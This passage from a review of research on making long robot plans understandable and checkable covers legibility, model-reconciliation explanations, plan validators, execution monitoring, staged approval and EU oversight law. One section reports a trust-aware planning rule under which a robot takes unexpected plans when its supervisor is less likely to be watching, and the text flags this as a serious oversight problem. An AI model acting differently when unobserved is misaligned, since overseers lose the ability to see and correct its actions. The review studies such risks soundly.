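The trade-off between legibility and plan length depends heavily on the task. With a small penalty, logistics plans became 43% more legible and 17% longer, which might be worthwhile. Grid plans became 22% longer with no measurable gain in legibility. In the blocks world, plans without a penalty were more than six times as long as necessary, because the robot could raise its score by repeating certain actions. A person would probably find such a plan harder to follow, even if she quickly guessed its goal.

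*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) extends legibility to tasks in which actions have uncertain results, and reports advantages over earlier methods in simulation.

The plans for Zhang's rover and most of Persiani and Hellström's tasks have more than ten steps, but those tests used computer models instead of human observers. No one in the experiments described here was asked to predict more than six steps, so it is unclear whether choosing a plan in these ways would help someone anticipate twenty.

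### When to pay for the expected plan

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) propose that a robot should act as its supervisor expects while her trust in it is low, and switch to more efficient plans once her trust is high. The supervisor decides for each task whether to watch the robot, and may stop it if it does something unexpected. She watches it less often as her trust grows.

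In one model, a human supervisor's trust rises by one level whenever the robot carries out the plan she expects. If it carries out an unexpected plan while she isn't watching, her trust also rises, because she sees only that the robot reached the goal. If she is watching, her trust may stay the same or fall.

Ignoring the effect on future trust, the efficient plan is the better choice when:

(1 − w) × cost of the efficient plan + w × cost of being stopped < cost of the expected plan

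Here w is the probability that the supervisor is watching. If the expected plan costs 17, the efficient plan costs 8, and being stopped costs 40 in total, the robot should use the efficient plan when w is below about 0.28. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiment, the estimated probability of watching was 0.72 at the lowest of four trust levels, 0.52 at the third and 0.23 at the highest. With these costs, the robot would use the efficient plan only at the highest level. The full model also counts the future benefit of building trust, and with most of the settings they tried, the robot started using the efficient plan at the third level.

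Zahedi and colleagues had 79 people supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. Their maps differed from the robot's, so its most efficient route often looked wrong to them. The combined cost of the robot's plans and the participants' monitoring averaged 156 with the trust-based rule and 3,170 when the robot always took the route they expected.

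The size of this saving probably depends on one of the four maps, where the expected route had a cost of 500, apparently because it led through rubble, and the efficient route had a cost of 19. On the other three maps, the costs were 8, 12 and 17 for the expected routes and 6, 6 and 8 for the efficient ones. A trust-based rule would save much less in a workplace where the differences were always this small.

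By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-based rule and 0.39 when the robot always took the efficient route. How trust developed did not differ significantly between the trust-based rule and always taking the expected route. The analysis excluded people who had watched three rounds or fewer, so it provides little evidence about supervisors who trust a robot from the start.

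The rule is a serious problem for oversight because the robot behaves most unexpectedly when people are least likely to be watching, and their trust can rise because they didn't see what it did. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, so nothing terrible happens when nobody is watching. If the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for unobserved failures, which would discourage the robot from building complete trust. Even then, someone who later has to account for the robot's actions would have to explain plans she didn't expect or see carried out.

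### Changing the room instead of the plan

Sometimes a robot can't follow the plan people expect, but changing the room can lead them to expect a plan it can follow. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to take the short route between two tables, but the robot can't fit through the gap and has to go round. If the owner puts up two barriers, customers can see that the short route is closed and will expect the robot to go round.

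Building a barrier costs money once, while a longer plan adds an expense every time the robot runs it. If a barrier costs as much as 200 detours, it is worth building for a robot that would otherwise take 50 detours a day, but not for one that visits the restaurant once. The barrier also has to suit all the robot's regular tasks, since making one route clearer may block another.

People can also rearrange a workspace so that a robot's goal becomes clear earlier, an approach called goal recognition design. A common measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps the robot can take on an efficient plan before its goal becomes clear.

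Suppose the mug robot has to put the mug on one of two open shelves that stand side by side. For either shelf, it goes to the table, picks up the mug and goes to the shelves. Its goal becomes clear only at the fourth step, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. If the owner moves one shelf to the other side of the room, the robot's goal becomes clear at the third step and the number falls to 2.

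Putting a door on one of the original shelves works even better. The one-armed robot has to open the door before it fetches the mug, so it first goes to the shelves if its goal is the closed shelf and to the table if its goal is the open one. The first step shows the goal, and the worst-case distinctiveness is 0. However, using the closed shelf takes six steps instead of four, and the early clue helps only an observer who knows that the robot has one hand.

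## What should a robot tell people about a long plan?

When a robot can't follow the plan people would expect, it can at least tell them what it will do. The simplest way is to read out every step. For the errand with ten items to put in the fridge, the list would have 43 steps, most of them walking back and forth with one item at a time. The list would be correct, but a listener would probably lose track long before the end. Even if she remembered every step, she might not know why the robot visits the fridge before it has anything to put inside.

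A useful account of a long plan leaves out most of the steps and may add facts that aren't in the plan. What to include depends largely on what the listener already believes.

### Correcting a mistaken picture of the robot

The visitor's expectation that the mug robot will fetch the mug first would be sensible if the robot had two arms. Repeating the steps to her won't help, because she is mistaken about the robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation with two planning tasks, the robot's own model and the person's model of the robot. Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the differences between them.

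Let π be the robot's plan and M the person's model. C(π, M) is the cost of π according to M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan according to M. The robot's plan looks wrong to her if:

C(π, M) > C*(M)

If the plan π couldn't work at all according to the person's model M, its cost C(π, M) is infinite. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M into a new model, M′. The explanation is complete if C(π, M′) = C*(M′), which means that no plan is better than π under the corrected model.

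Suppose every action costs 1. The visitor thinks the robot can open things, close things and pick things up while its other hand is full, so in her model these three operators lack the precondition "hand empty". The robot's plan costs 7 in her model, whatever it tells her:

| What the robot tells her | Cost of her cheapest plan | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | No |
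| It needs an empty hand to close things | 6 | No |
| It needs an empty hand to pick things up | 6 | No |
| It needs an empty hand to open things | 7 | Yes |
| All three facts | 7 | Yes |

One correction is enough here. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest complete set of corrections a minimally complete explanation. To find it, their program tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, and computes the optimal plan each time.

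In tests, blocks-world and rover tasks with ten differences between the models needed one to three corrections. Logistics tasks needed four or five, although they had only five differences. The search can be slow, since ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of corrections. On two of four blocks-world problems, the search took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

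A short explanation may no longer justify a plan once the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch, so its plan has no separate step for crouching. Someone who knows none of this will accept the plan once she hears that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan will seem to lack a step. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that stays complete whatever else she learns about how her understanding differs from the robot's. For Fetch, it consists of two facts: moving requires crouching, and tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

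Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the robot's, even where hers is more accurate. A visitor who suggests putting the mug down beside the fridge may be right, but a robot whose model lacks that action may still correct her. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a person to dispute a correction, which could change the robot's model instead. They also warn that a planner could deceive people if it is free to offer corrections that contradict its own model.

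### Do corrections help people judge a plan?

In a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The robot had current information about where rubble blocked the corridors of a damaged building, while its human commander had an outdated map.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. When asked only to show that the route was correct and the best available, most people marked every difference. When also asked to give as little information as possible, most gave a minimally complete explanation. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes in their own words, some of which compared the route's cost with the cost of alternatives.

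In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was the best or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation took off 5. A large majority of those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. Participants also asked for one about a third of the time when the route was the best on their own map, so they couldn't always recognise a good plan even when their map supported it.

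The study also found that a robot could use lower-cost plans if it explained itself. Its lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Explicable plans, which already looked best on the commander's map, needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

This is fairly good evidence that people can use corrections, but the researchers didn't test a group without them. Participants judged a route drawn on a map, which is easier to take in than a list of 43 steps. The theory also assumes that a person with the right facts can find the best plan as well as the planner can. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that even someone with exactly the robot's model may be unable to tell whether its plan is valid or the best available. The visitor can rework a seven-step errand in her head once she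 knows about the robot's arm, but such a correction may not be enough for a much longer plan. Even after a complete explanation, a plan can be hard to predict when several orders are equally good, as with the ten errands.

### Finding out what the person believes

Chakraborti and colleagues assume the robot already has the person's model, written in PDDL. In practice, two people may ask the same question for different reasons. Suppose one visitor thinks the mug robot has two arms, and another knows it has one but thinks the fridge is already open. Both may ask why it is going to the fridge before the table. The first needs to hear that the robot can't open the door with its hand full, and the second that the door is shut. If the robot can't tell which visitor it is talking to, it can mention both facts, but this becomes impractical as possible misunderstandings multiply.

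*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot already has a model of what its user believes, because describing all those beliefs would be cumbersome for the user. Its system gives a language model the user's question and the robot's data about objects and surroundings, and the language model predicts where the user's beliefs differ from that data, including beliefs about the current state of the room. The question provides clues to these beliefs. For example, "Why don't you hold the mug in your other hand?" reveals a belief about the robot's arms, while "Why are you going over there?" does not.

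A robot that works with the same person for months can also keep track of what that person has learned. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a design in which one language model writes an explanation from the robot's recent activity and a second adapts it to what the user already knows. This should avoid repetition, although the user may have forgotten something the robot said three weeks ago.

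Even if the robot has the right model of the person, it may have to choose between several explanations with the same number of corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites a study in which users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. The number of corrections is therefore only a rough guide to which explanation a person would prefer.

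### Which steps to mention first

Sometimes the listener understands the robot well enough but doesn't know what it is doing. Robots usually describe their plans from the first step to the last. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) proposes starting with the steps that reveal the most about the plan.

Their rule measures the information gain of a set of steps, o:

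IG(o) = log P(π, b | o) − log P(π, b)

Here π is the robot's plan, b is the goal and beliefs behind it, and P is the probability the listener assigns to both being true. The robot mentions the steps that raise this probability most. A step that isn't in the plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the rule never selects a false statement.

Suppose a listener thinks the mug robot is equally likely to be putting the mug in the fridge, putting a plate in the fridge or bringing the mug to the sink. Assume she has one plan in mind for each errand and rules out any plan that lacks the step she hears. If the robot says it will go to the fridge first, two errands remain and the true one has a probability of 1/2. "Pick up the mug" also leaves two. "Put the mug in the fridge" leaves only one, although it is the sixth step. The first two statements each have a gain of 0.58 bits, and the third has a gain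 of 1.58 bits.

Persiani and Hellström tested the rule with ten participants and 12 scenarios in a simulated warehouse. In each scenario, a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, sometimes recharging on the way. Its plans averaged 9.14 actions. Participants read one more action at a time, then chose the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know. The order of the actions varied between scenarios:

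| Order of telling | Share of the plan needed for about 85% correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most informative first | About 20%, or two actions |
| Backwards from the last step | About half |
| Forwards from the first step | Almost all |

The informative order had a statistically significant advantage over forwards order (p = 0.0014) and backwards order (p = 0.04). In Persiani and Hellström's example, the informative order starts with the two objects and the exit door and leaves the corridor trips until last. Computer tests on six standard planning domains, with optimal plans averaging 13 to 36 steps, suggest that backwards order also works fairly well because the last steps of a plan often achieve the goal. Someone who knows the goal can infer much of the rest.

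The study had only ten participants and tested only whether they could identify the robot's goal. A robot could simply have stated its goal. An overseer who had given the robot that goal would learn little from these steps.

The same rule can select different steps for her because it depends on what she already knows. If she expects the robot to fetch the mug first, "go from the sink to the fridge" is informative because that step isn't in her expected plan. It prepares her for the robot's first move, but she still needs the correction about its arm to understand why the robot goes there first.

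Persiani and Hellström's program finds the best set of steps by comparing every combination. Choosing three steps from a plan of twenty means comparing 1,140 sets, and choosing five from a plan of forty means 658,008. A robot with a long plan would probably need a faster approximation, such as building the set one step at a time.

A robot also has to choose how many steps to mention. Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020), in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener requires and no more. In preliminary results from *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, short explanations of a robot's unexpected actions scored about as well as detailed ones on a scale of how transparent the robot seemed, which suggests that a short explanation may be enough.

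### Summaries with adjustable detail

Instead of selecting a few steps, a robot can describe the whole plan in larger units. This is easiest if it plans with a hierarchical task network, which specifies how to divide large tasks into smaller ones until only ground actions remain. The planner's divisions form a tree, and the robot can report any level of it. For the ten-item errand, the levels might be:

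| What the robot reports | Lines |
|---|---|
| Put the shopping in the fridge | 1 |
| Open the fridge, load ten items, close the fridge | 3 |
| Open the fridge, put away each item by name, close the fridge | 12 |
| Every ground action | 43 |

An overseer could start with a three-line summary of the plan and expand only the line she wants to check. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a review of research on robots that reason about people's beliefs, cites work by Kerzel and colleagues in which explanations at several levels improved people's comprehension.

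A planner that doesn't use task networks produces a flat list of actions, so a program has to group them afterwards. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) turns plans into ordinary sentences with causal explanations, and shortens the description by merging actions that involve the same objects. For example, picking up the mug and putting it in the fridge could become one sentence about moving the mug. *PlanVerb* also adapts verbalization space, an idea from robot navigation that lets a system vary its description along dimensions including abstraction (for example, map coordinates or room names), locality (which part of the route to describe) and specificity (how much detail to give).

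A true summary can leave out a step that matters. Suppose the fridge is full, so the mug robot makes room by taking out a tub of yoghurt and leaving it on the table. "Put the mug in the fridge" is still a correct summary, and it names the step that best reveals the goal. But the owner would want to know about the yoghurt, because it will spoil.

A program could catch some of these cases by comparing the states at the start and end of the plan and reporting any change that isn't part of the goal, such as the yoghurt on the table. This wouldn't catch temporary effects. In the ten-item errand, the fridge is open from step 2 until step 43 but closed at the start and end. To catch this, the program would have to check the states in between and need a rule that an open fridge is undesirable. The program also couldn't report an effect that is missing from the robot's operators.

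A listener may also fill the gaps incorrectly. Some systems present a few representative steps and rely on the person to reconstruct the rest. Sreedharan and colleagues note that most of this work assumes the person understands the task correctly. If the visitor hears only that the robot will pick up the mug and put it in the fridge, she will probably imagine it opening the door in between with its other hand. A summary therefore works better after the robot has corrected any important mistakes the listener has about what it can do.

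### Answers from the robot's record

People often ask about a robot's behaviour after the event, when the plan alone can't tell them whether the robot carried it out. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, describe a system called H-EMV that answers from a record of up to two months. It organises the record as a tree:

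1. The lowest level holds raw data, such as camera images, joint positions, speech and the current action and goal.
2. The next level describes the objects in each scene and their positions relative to each other.
3. Above this, the system groups scenes into events, and events into goals.
4. A language model groups the goals under broader summaries, then summarises those, until one entry covers everything.

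To answer a question, another language model starts at the top and opens only the branches that seem relevant. It can also query a vision model about stored images if the text doesn't contain the answer.

H-EMV's accuracy fell as the record grew. In a simulated household, with correct data about objects and actions, it answered 48% of questions fully correctly when the record covered five short episodes and 34% when it covered 100. The share answered at least partly correctly fell from 74% to 62%. On 30 questions about 3.3 hours of recordings from a real humanoid robot, ARMAR-7, the best version answered 43% fully correctly and 70% at least partly correctly. These systems used language models from 2024, so systems with current models would probably do better.

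Bärmann and colleagues examined 20 wrong or partly wrong answers about ARMAR-7 and found that in 19 of them the language model had failed to find the right part of the record. In one case, it described the wrong occasion on which the robot had grasped the milk. Seven of the 20 answers involved problems in building the tree, including summaries as vague as "performed various actions". An overseer should therefore ask for the time and images behind an answer, which the lowest level of the tree stores.

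A robot that works for years can't keep every image. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called H²-EMV that deletes old entries. By default, it might keep raw observations for 15 minutes and goals for a day. When an entry expires, a language model decides whether to keep it longer, using rules learned from what the user has asked the robot to remember. A deleted entry leaves a marker for the period it covered, so the record shows that something is missing. The system reduced the size of the record by 45% and the computation for each question by 35%.

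Forgetting greatly reduces accuracy the first time someone asks about a kind of event. In the simulated tests, systems that forgot answered about half as many first-round questions correctly as a comparable system that kept everything. The researchers timed these questions to come after the relevant details were due to expire, so the loss would be smaller in ordinary use. After feedback, accuracy on a second round of similar questions rose by 70%.

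This works better for everyday questions, such as where the robot left the keys, than for accident investigations. People may never have asked about the angle of the fridge door before the mug breaks. On ARMAR-7, H²-EMV did most of its forgetting overnight, so evidence of an unremarkable early mistake could be gone before anyone looked for it. Someone who has to account for a robot's actions would need a rule that preserves detailed records, including those of earlier steps, whenever something goes wrong.

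The tree links actions to goals, but Bärmann and colleagues don't describe it as storing causal links. It might show that the robot opened the fridge at 6.02 while putting a mug away, but not that it opened the fridge first because it needed its only hand to do so. To explain the order later, the robot would also have to save its plan and the operators it used at the time, since a learning robot's operators may have changed by then.

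### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a planner's output or a robot's record into fluent answers, and people tend to like the result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visualisations of how AI systems made decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations significantly increased people's sense that they understood the decisions and their trust in the AI. But these were people's own ratings, and the visualisations didn't concern robots.

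*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI model after reading explanations of its behaviour, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. It compares this with the illusion of explanatory depth, a finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil that people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail.

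The family-afternoon study by Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar gap between how helpful people found a language model and how well they planned with it. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such relationship in the fixed-template group. Asking questions may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more and planned better. The language model correctly interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions, but the researchers didn't measure how accurately it summarised the answers.

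Language models also tend to give too much detail. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that spoken explanations from these models can be long-winded and interrupt what people are doing, especially in groups. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a language model rewrites factual comparisons of two robot plans. A few of the rewritten explanations still listed almost every difference between the plans, which brought back the original problem of a correct list that is too long to follow. The paper recommends that users inspect explanations for their own tasks and adjust the model's instructions, and says a user study is still needed.

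A useful study would measure confidence and accuracy together. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants guess a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions and rate their confidence, first without an explanation and then with one. Researchers could do the same with a robot by stopping a twenty-step plan at step 5 and asking people what comes next and why. An explanation that made people more confident but no more accurate would be harmful, because an overseer would see less reason to check the plan.

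## How can people check a long plan before and while it runs?

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one or predicting which one a robot will choose, both of which can take an enormous amount of computation. A person or program starts from the initial state, confirms that the first step's preconditions hold, applies its effects, and does the same for each later step. One pass through the plan is enough, whether it came from a search, a language model or a human.

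### One pass through the steps

For the mug errand, the pass looks like this:

| Step | Preconditions met | Robot at | In the hand | Mug | Fridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | sink | nothing | on the table | closed |
| 1. go to the fridge | 1 of 1 | fridge | nothing | on the table | closed |
| 2. open the fridge | 3 of 3 | fridge | nothing | on the table | open |
| 3. go to the table | 1 of 1 | table | nothing | on the table | open |
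| 4. pick up the mug | 3 of 3 | table | mug | in the hand | open |
| 5. go to the fridge | 1 of 1 | fridge | mug | in the hand | open |
| 6. put the mug in the fridge | 3 of 3 | fridge | nothing | in the fridge | open |
| 7. close the fridge | 3 of 3 | fridge | nothing | in the fridge | closed |

The last row satisfies both goal conditions, so the plan is valid. The whole check covers 15 preconditions and two goal conditions.

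A plan validator is a program that does this automatically. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) cites VAL, a validator from 2004 that checks PDDL plans and can handle continuous change. A validator can also check a plan that a person suggests. The visitor who expects the robot to fetch the mug first could enter her own plan, and the validator would stop at "open the fridge" and report that the robot's hand isn't empty. When she asked the planner for such a plan, it could tell her only that none existed.

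The work of checking a plan grows in proportion to its length. Loading ten items takes 43 steps and 98 checks, about six times as many as the mug errand. A computer can do this easily, but a person who gets each check right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete all 98 without an error only 37% of the time.

A validator would pass the eight-step plan with the pointless trip to the table, because it doesn't check how good a plan is. A program has to search again to show that no better plan exists.

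### Rules about what happens along the way

The goal describes only the final state, so an overseer needs another way to rule out unwanted events earlier in the plan. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to check programs, can express rules against such events. Grigorev and colleagues use three of its operators: G means "always", F means "at some point", and U means "until". The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or".

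| Rule | Formula | Does the mug plan obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never hold a knife near a person | G ¬(holding a knife ∧ person nearby) | Yes |
| If the fridge is open, close it at some point | G (¬fridge open ∨ F fridge closed) | Yes |
| Leave the mug on the table until the fridge is open | mug on the table U fridge open | Yes |
| Keep the fridge open only while standing at it | G (¬fridge open ∨ robot at the fridge) | No, it breaks the rule at step 3 |

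A validator can check these rules in the same pass, because it already computes every state. The last rule would catch the open fridge, which is missed when only the first and last states are compared. But no plan made from the robot's five operators can satisfy that rule, so the owner would have to drop it or give the robot somewhere beside the fridge to put the mug down.

A rule about states can also miss what happens between them. Suppose the robot carries a knife from the counter to the dining table, and nobody is near either place. The plan obeys the first rule in the table, but the robot may pass someone's chair on the way. To enforce "never carry a knife past a person", a program has to check the path as well as the plan, and recheck the path if the person moves.

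### When the description is wrong

Validators and temporal rules depend on the operators. If an operator omits a condition, a validator can approve a plan that will fail, such as the original seven-step plan when a stool blocks the fridge door. If an operator is missing, the validator can reject a plan that would work, such as one in which the robot puts the mug down to open the door. Grigorev and colleagues give the example of a robot that pours water into an upside-down glass. If no precondition requires the glass to be upright, pouring will pass the check.

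The starting state can be wrong too. The *LADDER* results showed that vision-language models often misjudge the state of a scene. A validator that relied on such a misjudgment would check the plan correctly but from the wrong starting state.

### How well people check plans

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that turns a robot's map of a real scene into an interactive simulation. To test whether seeing a plan run in simulation helps people judge it, the researchers asked 93 participants to predict whether plans would succeed. The participants saw a photograph of the scene with either a video of the robot's 3D map or a video of the plan running in simulation.

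Some of the plans broke a precondition partway through. In one, a single-armed robot picked up several blocks before putting any down. In another, a robot tried to put a traffic cone on a dumpster that was too high for it to reach. With the simulation, participants' accuracy on these plans rose by up to 18%. In the other plans, the robot could carry out every step, and participants had to judge whether the result would be right. Their accuracy on these also rose, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

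The simulation can display an error message when a step fails, so the first result may partly reflect people's ability to read a message, which is useful but doesn't show that they understood the plan better. The second result more fairly tests whether watching a plan helps people judge it, and there the evidence is weak. The study also had only a handful of scenes, so it provides little evidence about plans of twenty steps or more.

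One task was to put a mug in a fridge, and the plan failed because the robot tried to open the door while holding something. Participants knew the robot had one arm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people misread such plans because the skill has a familiar name. To most people, "PickUp" means using one hand while the other stays free. If this explanation is right, correcting people's beliefs about a robot, as model reconciliation does, may not be enough, because these participants already had the right belief but may not have applied it when they read the steps. A name such as "pick up with the only hand" might help, but the study didn't test this.

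### Checking plans automatically

Gauthier and colleagues also used the simulation to correct plans written by language models. If a step breaks a precondition, the simulator returns an error message to the planner. A second language model, the judge, compares the states before and after the plan and labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe, with a reason. The planner can use this feedback to revise its plan up to five times.

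They tested three versions of GPT-5 on five tasks, such as building a block tower and preparing vegetables, with five runs of each task:

| Planner | Success at first | Success after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

The average gain was about 39 percentage points. The longest task, slicing two vegetables and putting them in a cooler, needed at least 17 steps. GPT-5 never completed it before feedback, but succeeded in four of five runs afterward. The planners often picked up an object before opening the container it was meant for, although their instructions said the robot had one arm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned this habit from human text. If so, a person and a language model checking the same plan may overlook the same mistake.

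These results come from the simulator that also supplied the feedback, so they don't show how often the plans would work on a real robot. The planners are from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes at first.

The judge can apply rules that nobody has written down. While the planners were preparing vegetables, it intervened seven times because the robot was using a knife too close to a person. It also twice rejected a block tower for not being inside a box, although the instructions didn't require a box. Because the judge normally compares only the first and last states, it could miss a fridge that stands open in between. It can instead check after every step, but this takes more computation.

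Grigorev and colleagues' system, VerifyLLM, checks plans without a simulation. A language model translates the task into temporal logic. A language model then reads the plan one action at a time, with a few actions on either side, and can remove, move or add steps. The researchers tested it on 71 household instructions, using plans from small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows the average number of errors per plan, compared with a reference plan, for plans by a one-billion-parameter Llama model:

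| Version of the plans | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Checked by the same small model | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| Checked by Claude, without temporal logic | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
| Checked by Claude, with temporal logic | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

With Claude, a larger model, order errors fell by 43%, but the number of missing actions hardly changed. The temporal logic contributed little, possibly because the formulas can be very loose. The paper's formula for making tea only requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve it at some point, so a plan that does these in reverse order would satisfy it. The scores may also overstate the errors, because a valid plan scores lower if it differs from the reference plan.

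VerifyLLM worked best with a window of five actions, and increasing the window to seven lowered its accuracy. In the ten-item errand, the steps that open and close the fridge are 41 steps apart, so they would never appear in the same window. A language model that reads a plan this way may catch mistakes among nearby steps but miss the connections between distant steps that make long plans hard for people.

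*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) checks plans by predicting how the scene will change. GPT-4o proposes three plans, and a neural network called a world model predicts the result of each step. A second network, the critic, checks whether the predicted changes are coherent and whether the last predicted scene meets the goal. If no plan passes, GPT-4o tries again, up to twice.

The system was tested on a real robot arm that moved coloured blocks, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. Without the check, GPT-4o's plans were correct in 93.3% of attempts and the robot completed the task in 53.3%. With the check, every plan was correct and the robot completed 83.3% of the tasks. All the remaining failures were slips in grasping or placing.

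Better plans can't explain most of this improvement, because only about four of the 28 failures without the check came from an incorrect plan. The robot also used the same skills in both conditions. The check may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or the robot may have had fewer slips by chance. Eze and Crick acknowledge that the tasks left little room for better planning and that scenes with more precondition conflicts would be a stronger test.

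In simulation, the system completed a chain of five subtasks 75% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o alone. Eze and Crick treat this difference as supporting but not conclusive evidence. The gain was larger in an assembly task with scattered nuts, where success rose from 17% to 58%, but only 61.8% of the plans that the critic accepted in that task succeeded.

Each round of planning took 24 seconds with the check and 3.4 seconds without it. The check also gives an overseer less to look at than PerceptTwin does, because the world model predicts numerical features of the scene instead of pictures. The overseer would see the critic's score but couldn't watch the predicted outcome.

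### Monitoring the plan as it runs

A check made before the robot starts can't account for what changes later. While the plan runs, execution monitoring compares the robot's observations with what the plan needs. The simplest monitor checks each step's preconditions just before the robot performs that step.

Suppose a child shuts the fridge while the mug robot is crossing the room to the table. The simple monitor finds nothing wrong, because picking up the mug doesn't require an open fridge. It detects the problem only when the robot returns to the fridge and tries to put the mug inside. By then the robot can't open the door because its hand is full.

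A better monitor uses the plan's causal links to track every fact that later steps still depend on. Before the robot picks up the mug, there are four such facts: the robot is at the table, the mug is on the table, the hand is empty and the fridge is open. This monitor would stop the robot while its hand was still free, so it could go back and open the door. It would also give an overseer a short list of things to watch.

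However, the robot may not be able to see the fridge from the table. It also needs a safe way to respond when it detects a problem, since stopping immediately could be dangerous if it is holding a pan of hot water.

Kim and colleagues group safety measures by whether they act during planning, while a policy is choosing movements, or during execution. They argue that a measure at only one of these stages doesn't make the whole system safe. They also find that methods for deciding when a robot's uncertainty should trigger an intervention are still immature.

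### Approving a few steps at a time

An overseer can approve a plan one stage at a time, reviewing each new stage after the robot has carried out the last. This suits people, who seem to look only a few moves ahead. It also helps with plans written by language models, which are more often correct when they are short. The robot can update its model of the room at each stage, so it might detect the stool before anyone approves opening the door.

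The disadvantage is that the robot has to keep stopping for approval. If an overseer divides the 43-step errand into opening the fridge, loading each of the ten items and closing the fridge, she has to give 12 approvals. If each takes 20 seconds, the robot waits four minutes in total. She also has to stay available throughout, although she may have handed over the job to save time.

She may also begin to approve stages without reading them. After nine harmless requests to load an item, she could easily miss that the tenth includes taking out the yoghurt and leaving it on the table. In the study by Zahedi and colleagues, supervisors watched the robot less often as they came to trust it. This is only indirect evidence, because the supervisors weren't approving the robot's plans. None of the experiments described here compared approving a whole robot plan with approving it in stages.

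Short stages can also hide the reason for a step. If the first stage of the mug errand ends at step 3, the overseer approves a plan to open the fridge and walk away without seeing why. A request for approval should therefore mention anything that later stages depend on, such as "the fridge will stay open until the mug is inside". It also helps to end stages where few causal links cross between them. In the ten-item errand, a good place is between putting down one item and fetching the next.

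A robot could instead ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as before it cuts something or pours a liquid. It would interrupt people less often, and each request would be more likely to deserve attention. But someone has to identify those steps in advance, and an action that seems harmless, such as picking up the mug after the fridge has closed, may lead to a dead end.

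The robot could also ask a person for help when an automatic check fails. Verify2Act instead carries out the best unverified plan if no plan passes after two more tries. This never happened in the robot tests with the full system, but it happened with 38% of plans when Eze and Crick substituted an older world model. Those unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones. If the robot had asked for help whenever this weaker check failed, it would have interrupted people often, with no sign that it was asking about the riskier plans.

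### What laws and standards require

Article 14 of the AI Act is the European Union's main rule on human oversight. INNOQ's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law with summaries, says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and detect unexpected performance. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

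However, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026, moving machinery, which includes most robots, to a list of products exempt from most of the Act's high-risk requirements. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the aim was to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

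The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including on human oversight. The current timetable is:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), apart from some provisions that apply earlier |
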